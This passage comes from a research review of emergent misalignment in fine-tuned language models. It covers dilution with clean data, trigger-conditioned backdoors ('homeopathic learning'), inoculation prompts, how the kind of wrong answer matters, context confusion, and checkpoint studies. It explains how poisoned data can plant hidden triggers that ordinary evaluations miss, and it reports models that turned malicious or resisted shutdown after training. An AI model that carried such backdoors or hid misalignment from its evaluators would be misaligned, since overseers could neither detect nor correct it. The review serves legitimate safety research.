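When the bad examples contain no trigger, lowering their share by adding clean data weakens their effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19–25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they added 30,000 ordinary examples to the same 1,500, the rate fell to 3–6%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

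They then added a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious to only the bad examples. With the same 30,000 ordinary examples, the model gave misaligned answers 49–54% of the time under that system prompt and 3–5% of the time without it. The effect did not require the malicious wording, because an arbitrary tag also produced it. With 6,000 bad examples, the rates were 39–44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. The ordinary examples thus mostly removed the misalignment on prompts that resembled them, but not on other prompts.

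### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Any regular difference between the bad examples and the clean ones can act as a trigger, even if nobody planted it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then asked the models the usual unrelated questions, with and without a reference to fish or the sea.

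When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment.

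Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a much larger effect. On plain questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The results were very different when the system prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, misaligned with the formatting instruction | GPT-4.1, misaligned with the formatting instruction |
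|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under this instruction with only 5% insecure code.

On the plain questions, these mixtures look safer than those of Wang and colleagues, where 25% secure code was not enough to prevent misalignment. The kind of clean data probably explains the difference. Secure code shows a model how to program, but not how to answer questions like those in the test, as helpful conversations do. With conversations in the training set, the plain questions are no longer far outside the training distribution, and the training examples most like them have clean labels.

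The rates under the formatting instruction also exceed the predicted maximum. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time after training on 20% bad examples. These models had learned separate rates for prompts that looked like code requests and those that did not.

On average, misalignment under the instruction rose steadily with the share of insecure code, as predicted, but the pattern differed on some questions. When Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its one wish, misaligned answers became less common at some higher shares of insecure code, which noisy-label theory does not predict. To check this result, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

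A similar effect can occur even when the training prompt asks for the wrong answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest help with everything else. Developers call this an inoculation prompt because it is meant to stop the model from adopting the behaviour in general. When the same prompt accompanied unrelated test questions, 21.6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 itself had written the wrong answers used for training.

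### Retraining on correct answers

A developer can also add the clean data afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples by their count, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which they describe as a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its general behaviour had recovered but it had not fully unlearned writing insecure code.

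The speed of this recovery may depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Rapid realignment largely disappeared when they controlled for answer length. If the correct answers are noticeably longer or shorter than the bad ones, a model might quickly adopt the new style and appear to have changed its values.

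Dubiński and colleagues tested whether retraining also removes conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misalignment fell to 0.1% on plain questions and to 0.41% under the formatting instruction, with most of the latter coming from two of the eight questions. Retraining did not remove misalignment completely, but it was far more effective than mixing the two kinds of data. A model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the same instruction.

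The classical theorems treat a training set as an unordered sample, so they cannot explain why the order matters so much. Backdoors from pretraining may fade more slowly. Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The rate depended on how they had originally mixed the data.

### Clean data that strengthens the effect

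In all of these experiments, clean data either reduced misalignment or confined it to certain prompts, but it can also do harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on aligned data can make a model misaligned. In four models, the change after fine-tuning kept the same direction when the study moved the threshold for a misaligned answer from 50 to 90. Clarke and colleagues found that bad examples with almost no effect alone can produce a backdoor when they are mixed with clean examples. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

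Clarke and colleagues' simplest case is an image classifier with ordinary noisy labels. They took a small network that could already classify the handwritten digits in MNIST and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set.

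The reason is that, without the clean images, every 0 to 4 in the training set was labelled "7", so the network could fit the wrong labels from the shapes of the digits and ignore the patch. It called 83.5% of new digits from 0 to 4 a 7 even when they had no patch. Once the clean images were added, only the patch predicted the wrong label. The network then applied the patch rule to digits that had never carried a wrong label.

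This is consistent with the classical theorems. Clean data corrected the errors, as expected, on unpatched digits from 0 to 4, which the enlarged training set contains. Errors rose on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, a combination that never occurs in training. Adding more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the error on those patched images to 6.2%, so adding data does not by itself cause the harm.

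Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. In one experiment, the fine-tuning prompts asked for the name of a bird. When the user was called Michael, the answer was a name that Americans used in the 1830s but no longer use, such as "Arctic Yager". Other users got current names. The researchers then asked the model general questions and had a judge look for signs of a 19th-century persona. After fine-tuning on 600 archaic examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When 20,000 examples with current names were added, the rate was 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

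However, the judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had marked as 19th-century in runs of another model, Gemma-3-4B, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. The true rates are probably well below those reported, but the archaic fragments that made up much of the remaining answers also appeared only in answers to Michael.

One surprising experiment uses no wrong training answers. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned Michael. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

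A model can pick up traits from another model's unrelated output, which is called subliminal learning, but here the transfer needed the clean lists. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Without clean data, even 100,000 lists from the German-speaking model produced at most 4% German.

When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero at both extremes and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking model. In a repeat of the experiment, the rate was only 36.7% at that share and peaked at a share of 35%, so the position and height of the peak are uncertain. In both sets of runs, the rate rose and then fell, which contradicts the prediction that an effect grows with the share of bad data.

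The effect also appears for misalignment, but it is weaker. The bad examples here were answers written to exploit a stated grading rule. For example, when the grade depended on keyword density, the answer was a definition made up only of keywords. The bad examples had an inoculation prompt that asked the model to satisfy the grader, while the clean examples had an ordinary assistant prompt. Each training set had 970 examples.

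When all 970 training examples were bad, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were bad, the rate was 15.7%. Under the assistant prompt, the rate stayed near its original level. Clarke and colleagues report the worst of five checkpoints for each run, which inflates these rates a little. The worst-checkpoint rate for models trained only on clean examples was 5.4%.

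### What the clean examples have to provide

The trigger is essential in the number experiment. Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts in nine versions of the experiment, including some in which more than 90% of the answers had been in German. The rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine.

The clean examples also have to resemble the bad ones. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German, and general instruction data had no effect in the bird experiment either. In the misalignment experiment, one general instruction set raised the rate to 9.7%, and mathematics problems left it at 6.0%. The clean data that best brought out the 19th-century persona gave modern names for the same birds that appeared under archaic names. A developer who dilutes errors in the natural way, by adding correct answers to the same kind of question, therefore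 also provides the sharpest contrast with the wrong answers.

Finally, there must be enough bad examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to answer Michael in German at about 500 lists from the German-speaking model, but not at 400. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of bad examples matters, but they found the amount of clean data almost irrelevant, whereas here it matters too. This may be because their bad examples openly displayed the behaviour, while the lists of numbers contain no visible German.

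### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain homeopathic learning with a regression model that has two features, the task and the trigger. In the number experiment, the task is to continue a list, and the trigger is the name Michael. Every bad example has both features, so the bad examples alone do not determine which one goes with the trait. A penalty on large coefficients favors the task. The task feature is strong because it reflects the whole format of the prompt and answer, so a small coefficient on it is enough to fit the data. The trigger is only a name, so it needs a larger coefficient and incurs a larger penalty.

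Let the full trait have size 1, and let t and g be the parts of it that the fitted model attributes to the task and the trigger. With n_p bad and n_c clean examples, the average fit minimizes

n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on the bad examples, which show the full trait. The second is the error on the clean examples, which have the task but not the trait. q ranges from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean prompts that differ from the bad ones only in the trigger. The constant a is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, and the much larger constant c is the penalty for attributing it to the trigger.

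An ordinary conversation may mention Michael but does not ask for a list of numbers, so only g affects the answer. Solving for g gives the fraction of the trait that appears in such a conversation:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 bad examples, c/n_p is 0.3. Without clean data, the last term is 1,500/50 = 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Almost all of the trait is attributed to the task, where the penalty is 30 times smaller. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, so the last term shrinks to 1,500/100,050, or about 0.015, and L rises to 1/1.315, or about 0.76.

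| Matching clean examples added to 5,000 bad ones | L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 20,000 | 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 0.77 |

If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 regardless of its amount. If there are few bad examples, c/n_p is large and keeps L low even with unlimited clean data. For a training set of fixed size, L is close to zero at both extremes and highest in between. With q = 1, L peaks at 50% bad examples, whereas the peak in the experiments was at 30–35%. However, for 30,000 examples the curve is almost flat between 30% and 50%, rising only from 0.81 to 0.83.

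Measurements inside two of the fine-tuned models support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far and in what direction the German instruction moves the original model's internal state. A model trained only on 100,000 lists from the German-speaking model moved slightly in that direction for every name, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for others, but still did not answer in German. A model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones moved 600 units for Michael, while its movement for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

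Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration and assume only that the rate of German answers rises with L, so the match between L = 0.76 and the observed 72.0% does not confirm the formula. The measured rate also changes more abruptly than L. With 100,000 clean examples, increasing the bad examples from 400 to 500 raises L from 0.21 to 0.25, but it raised the measured rate from 0% to 18%.

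Some results contradict the formula. Without clean data, L can never exceed a/(a + c), which is 0.03 with these constants, yet Gemma-3-4B learned to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 or more bad lists and no clean ones. The formula also implies that more examples of both kinds always raise L. But when a misaligned model wrote the lists for Michael, the misalignment rate was 70% with 4,743 bad and 95,257 clean lists, and only 26% with 150,000 of each.

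The formula also leaves out the training procedure. With 500 bad lists, adding clean ones began to weaken the effect at about the point where the average batch contained less than one bad example. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered even more. Gemma-3-4B learned the German backdoor with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, but did not learn it with plain gradient descent at any of the three learning rates Clarke and colleagues tried.

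## Experiments that vary the kind of wrong answer

Scattered errors affect the trained task differently from errors that follow a pattern. If the same distinction applies to off-task behaviour, harmless slips should not change a model's general behaviour at any noise rate, and only errors with a shared harmful purpose should change it. Several teams have tested this by varying the kind of wrong answer while keeping the share of wrong answers fixed.

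### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether wrong answers with no harmful content can misalign a model. They used school-level mathematics problems, trivia, and questions about cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model answer each question wrongly in a confident tone, then rewrite its answer three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the team sorted the answers into five levels. They deleted the instructions to answer wrongly, so the training data contained only questions and wrong answers.

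The table shows examples that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote in the same way.

| Level | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | What is 90% of half of 240? (108) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid | Sets up 120 × 0.9 correctly, then gives 110 |
| 3 | London | Takes the maximum to be 360 and gives 324 |
| 5 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico | Gets several steps wrong and gives 240 |

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level and then asked it the open questions from the insecure-code study. After training on the mildest mathematics errors, 4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. Misalignment also rose with wrongness in the other three domains. The model largely kept its general capability. Scores on a knowledge test fell modestly after training on some of the trivia levels, and instruction-following fell somewhat after training on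 the cooking data, but neither loss grew consistently with wrongness.

The team also gave the original model multiple-choice questions that listed the true answer beside one wrong answer from each level, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. In all four domains, the lower the probability the model had assigned to a kind of answer, the more misaligned it became after training on that kind. The correlation had a magnitude above 0.8 on the standard questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute.

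When asked new questions from the trained domain, the model wrote answers roughly as wrong as those in its training data. On multiple-choice questions, however, it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so training had not simply replaced its beliefs. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

These correlations cannot establish the cause, because wrongness and disbelief rise together across the five levels. In mathematics, more wrong steps mean more wrong tokens, so the noise rate per token rises even though the final answer is always wrong. A rising noise rate is a weaker explanation in the other three domains, where each answer is a single sentence.

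The 60% figure also does not hold across experiments. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on wrong mathematics solutions and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although deception rose by 0.31 on EMERGE's scale. Their models and data differed from those in *Knowingly Wrong*, and their learning rate of 10⁻⁵ was a fifth of the one used there.

### One false fact, told in two ways

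A second experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues comes closer to separating belief from wrongness, because it keeps the false claim the same. They chose twelve facts that the model already believed, such as that Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016. For each fact, they built two training sets that asserted the same falsehood, in this example that Remain had won.

For the first set, the team told the model writing the answers to be incorrect about the topic, to rely on the false claim and never to admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which Remain had won, including what happened afterwards, and told the model it knew this to be true. The answers in both sets were of similar length and covered the same kinds of question. The team again deleted the instructions before training.

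On the standard questions, the coherent story caused less misalignment than the instructed falsehood for all twelve facts. On the second set, it caused less for eleven and tied on the twelfth, a fact about mitochondria. The gap was wide for some facts, including one about Pluto, and almost zero for others.

To see what the model believed after training, the team used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether it represents a statement as true. They calculated

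surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

A high value means the model still represents the original fact as true even though it now asserts the opposite. Surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 for the instructed falsehoods and 0.80 for the stories, excluding Pluto, where misalignment was higher than the measure predicted. Most models trained on stories had come to represent the false claim as truer than the original fact. But the stories tended to cause less misalignment even at the same level of surviving belief, so this measure does not capture every difference between the two sets.

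Harmful content does not explain the difference. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact set it screened, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged more than 75% of the answers in a set of bad medical advice.

Another possible explanation, which the experiment does not rule out, is that the fine-tuned model learned something about the writer's deceptive role as well as about the false fact. A copy of the model wrote both sets of answers, after being told to deceive for one set and to believe the false fact for the other. The experiments with number lists showed that a model's answers can carry traces of its instructions even when readers cannot see them in the text. Repeating the experiment with answers written by people, or by an unrelated model, would help to separate the two explanations.

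### Why the noise rate misses the difference

Every answer in both datasets about Britain gets the central claim wrong. If each answer counts as one label, both datasets always change "Leave won" to "Remain won", so they have the same noise rate and transition matrix. The classical theorems would therefore treat them as equivalent. The theorems also assume that the learner chooses among candidate rules by how well they fit the labels, with no prior information about which labels are true.

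A pretrained model does have such an opinion, and it can fit the false answers in at least two ways. It can revise its belief about the referendum, which mainly affects its answers about Britain, or it can keep the belief and learn to assert things it represents as false, which could affect its answers on any subject. The coherent story seems to make the first easier, while the bare assertion favours the second.

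This also makes it harder to separate scattered errors from structured ones. The final numbers in the worst mathematics answers are scattered, but the answers all contradict what the model had already learned. The MNIST network trained only on random wrong labels similarly learned the rule "not the true digit". Classifying noise by the answers alone can miss a pattern that appears only when they are compared with what the model had already learned.

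Cross-entropy may also contribute, because the answers a model finds least probable change its weights the most. Dubiński and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on wrong trivia answers that ranged from typical to untypical of each model's own writing. Misalignment under the trigger prompts rose with the answers' loss. But an answer can have a high loss because of its style as well as its falsehood, so future experiments need to match answers for loss to isolate the role of belief.

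### Obvious and subtle errors

Wang and colleagues also varied how obvious the errors were. For each question in their eight advice fields, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Many of the obvious errors were cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle errors contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o three times on each dataset.

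Both kinds of error caused broad misalignment, while the correct advice did not. The subtle errors caused slightly more of it on average. If disbelief were the cause, the cartoonish errors would seem likely to cause more, since a model should find them harder to believe.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples. Models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers, so the scoring could have hidden some of their bad behaviour.

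The two experiments also measure different things. Wang and colleagues divided errors by how obvious they are to a reader, and did not measure what GPT-4o believed. Since GPT-4o wrote both kinds on request, it may have recognized both as false. The mildest errors in *Knowingly Wrong* are closer to mistakes a model might make by accident. Both of Wang and colleagues' datasets could therefore consist of answers that GPT-4o already largely disbelieved, and making such answers more wrong makes little difference.

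Unlike most wrong trivia answers, bad advice can also do harm. Subtly bad advice may even suggest more malice than blatantly bad advice, because a user is more likely to follow it. The small gap therefore does not seriously conflict with the results on belief, but it does count against the simpler idea that more blatant errors always cause more misalignment. Domingues and colleagues relied on that idea when they chose the most overt version of each training set for EMERGE.

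### Topic, task and format

Two sets of equally wrong answers can also differ in the task the model was given. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's domain (its topic) from its task (the kind of response requested). They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). For each of the twelve combinations, they wrote 4,100 training prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned response.

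Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on the misaligned responses from each combination, then tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in others too, but it was less likely to produce misaligned critiques. Misalignment did pass easily between advice and tutoring, though. They suggest this is because both tasks let the model tell the user directly what to do. The pattern was similar on 240 further prompts covering 29 topics.

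Some tasks also offer more opportunity for harm. An answer about a risky investment can easily include a plausible but dangerous recommendation, whereas a summary of a mathematics text has little room for one. When a language model rated prompts for this opportunity without seeing any answers, higher-rated prompts tended to produce more misaligned answers. Misaligned answers may therefore be rare in summarization partly because the task offers little opportunity for harm.

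Askin and colleagues removed this complication by using an artificial language. Each prompt contains a task label and a sequence of steps, and the label determines which step the model should return. For one task, the "aligned" answer is the last step and the "misaligned" answer is the first. Neither is harmful, and the model has no human characters to imitate. After pretraining a small model and teaching it the aligned answers, they retrained it on the misaligned answers for a single combination of domain and task. The misaligned behavior still spread widely to other domains within the same task, but much less to other tasks. Spread within a task can evidently occur without any notion of harm, although this does not explain why a chat model's answers become malicious.

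In the artificial language, changes also spread further across domains when the model had learned the task well beforehand. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task uses the same internal computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in the others. The evidence is a correlation across only six tasks.

The format of an answer affects how much misalignment it causes, even when its content stays the same. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as advice. They also rewrote unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, such as turning a stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into a function that returns that preference. The advice or chat version caused more misalignment than the code version, and switching to code cut the rate by 52.5% on average.

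The usual test questions are conversational, so the effects of training on advice may spread to them more easily than the effects of training on less similar material. Li and colleagues tested this idea on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the best-performing layer in each case and groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the relationship look tighter than it would for individual prompts.

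The 52.5% drop may not come from format alone, because an advice version and a code version can also differ in loss and in length. Length accounted for much of the rapid realignment that Rao and colleagues examined.

The relation between how often a trait appears in one domain and in another also seems fairly stable across models. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait inside and outside the trained domain. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the results for each pair of domains fall close to a straight line, with about the same slope across model families and sizes. The large differences between models in EMERGE are compatible with this if models trained on the same data move different distances along the same line.

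### Side effects at a noise rate of zero

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* shows that correct training data can also cause these side effects. Four small models learned from 1,000 answers that were appropriate in their own setting, then answered questions in a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. The table shows the range of misalignment rates across the models.

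| Training answers | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select farm animals for breeding by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keep and share research data | Privacy of app users' data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describe risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | Physical safety of people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The study calls this effect context confusion. It is much narrower than emergent misalignment, since no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the original eight questions. The test questions were deliberately worded like the training prompts. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

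Adding 50 correct answers about user privacy brought misalignment back to about its original level, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help on the privacy questions. Nothing in the training data on research records limited the rule "keep the data". The 50 privacy examples did limit it, but a developer would have to know in advance which setting to cover.

The effect also occurs with data that was not made for the experiment. The study found 391 examples in Dolly, a widely used instruction dataset, that ask the model to choose between options, for example which vehicle to avoid if you do not want a flat tyre. Training on these examples increased misaligned answers about which groups of people to avoid hiring more than training on 391 randomly chosen Dolly examples did.

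*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) reported a broader change, in which training on outdated bird names gave a model a 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues later strengthened the effect by adding modern names. The noise rate here depends on the standard of correctness, because an outdated name is wrong today but was right when naturalists used it. A 19th-century persona explains every outdated name without counting any of them as an error.

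A related dataset contains 90 innocuous personal answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. No single answer is false or harmful. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it. When prompts used the distinctive format of the 90 examples, the model gave its identity as Hitler in 31% of its answers, and 11% of its answers to open questions were misaligned. These effects depended on the combination of answers, which a noise rate cannot capture because it is calculated from each label separately.

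The source of the answers can matter too. Askin and colleagues had misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B answer ordinary prompts, then removed any answers that a judge found unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. After fine-tuning on the rest, fresh copies of the original model gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original. Fine-tuning on the misaligned models' answers to mathematics problems instead produced a rate of 25.6%. Obvious errors are unlikely to explain increases this large, though the judge may have missed some bad answers.

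Such datasets may be common. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that each increase one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets correctly identified an induced behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues also cite a case at Anthropic in which a dataset on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

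The figure of 6,575 may include datasets with small effects, because a dataset qualified if its effect exceeded the uncertainty in the original model's rate and it produced at least three clear examples. The team selected datasets that looked natural without requiring them to be correct, so some may contain wrong answers. The other experiments still show that a low or even zero noise rate does not rule out off-task side effects.

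### The missing comparison of random and systematic errors

The most direct test of the theory would fix the share of wrong answers, replace systematic errors with random ones, and measure off-task behaviour. A literature search found no study that does this. Khan and Misri came closest by training Laya with scattered errors and with confusable ones at the same 20% rate, but they measured only its accuracy on the trained task. The experiments on belief, subtlety and format measure off-task behaviour, but none includes random errors as a comparison.

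Multiple-choice questions would suit such a test because they are among the few fine-tuning tasks where symmetric noise can be defined exactly. An experimenter could choose 20% of the questions at random and train one model on randomly chosen wrong options for them, a second model on the most tempting wrong option for each, and a matched control on only correct answers. All three would then answer the same open-ended questions on other subjects.

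The noise rate should be well below 100%, so that the model cannot fit the random errors with the rule "choose something false". If 20% of the questions, chosen at random, have wrong answers, that rule fails on the other 80%, and the prompts contain no information about when to apply it.

If noisy-label theory carries over, random errors should do less harm than tempting ones, because the model can only memorize them one by one. If disbelief matters more, random errors could do as much harm or more, because a random wrong answer is usually less believable than a tempting one. The experimenter could further separate the effects by adding a group with consistent but implausible errors and matching all the wrong answers for loss.

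## Checkpoint studies of when off-task behaviour appears

Under the simplest assumption, fine-tuning on wrong answers that share a harmful pattern should change a model's off-task behaviour at about the time it learns the task. Researchers can test this with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during fine-tuning.

### Insecure code first, misalignment later

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code. The open models had 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each made one pass through 5,400 examples, in about 43 steps of 128, and had a counterpart trained on secure code. They ran this twice, with different random seeds, and saved checkpoints every few steps.

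Schreiber and Goldstein tested off-task behaviour with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than its secure-code counterpart.

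GPT-4o became misaligned, as did five of the 12 open models: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B with both seeds, and three others with only one. For each of these seven open-model runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last "safe" checkpoint, defined as one that did not differ significantly from the secure-code counterpart. They then used coding prompts held out from training to measure how much of its final tendency to write insecure code the model had acquired by that checkpoint.

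| Model and seed | Final gap in alignment score | Last safe step (of 40) | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

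On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases, stopping at the safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task.

### The case for overtraining

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable artifact of overtraining, meaning training that continues after the model has learned the task. Their best evidence is the second DeepSeek-V3.1 run. After eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, the model had fully learned to write insecure code but showed no detectable misalignment, which suggests that learning the task is not enough to misalign a model. The other 32 steps did not measurably improve performance on the task, yet they produced the largest gap in the study.

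An experiment on GPT-4o provides further support. OpenAI does not give customers intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, while its gap from the secure-code model shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one reduced rate, so a different one might have narrowed the gap further.

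### What counts as a safe checkpoint

A difference can fail to reach significance because it is small or because the measurement is noisy. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended 1.34 points below its secure-code counterpart, but Schreiber and Goldstein counted it as unaffected because the difference was not significant (p = 0.205). Qwen3-235B's smaller gap of 1.02 points was significant, so they counted it as misalignment. A checkpoint could therefore score more than a point below its counterpart and still be counted as unaffected. A stricter test would require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie close to zero.

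The search for the safe checkpoint also runs backward from the end of training and stops at the first checkpoint it reaches without a significant difference. A late checkpoint where misalignment dipped by chance would count as safe even if earlier checkpoints had been misaligned. With only seven cases from five models, a few such errors could noticeably change the 93% average. The DeepSeek-V3.1 result is more reliable, because the gap in the run that Schreiber and Goldstein plot stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

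A model may also seem safe because ordinary prompts do not reveal how it has changed. Schreiber and Goldstein tested for this by adding system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. The table gives the share of completions that scored 3 or less for alignment.

| Training | DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" prompt | Qwen3-235B, three hostile or insecure-code prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 36% | 21–27% |
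| Insecure code, stopped early | 45% | 43–48% |
| Insecure code, full run | 74% | 52–53% |

Stopping fine-tuning early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1. In Qwen3-235B it mostly hid the change, much as mixing in ordinary conversations did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

### Smaller models and other training data

When trained on insecure code, only open models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, including one with 4 billion parameters.

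Other teams have had similar results with bad advice. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Turner and colleagues used bad medical, financial and sports advice to consistently misalign models as small as half a billion parameters. In the paper's own experiments, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code, and 20–26% of the time after training on bad legal, medical or security advice. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports a rate of 40% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after one pass through 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant effect in the same model after training on insecure code.

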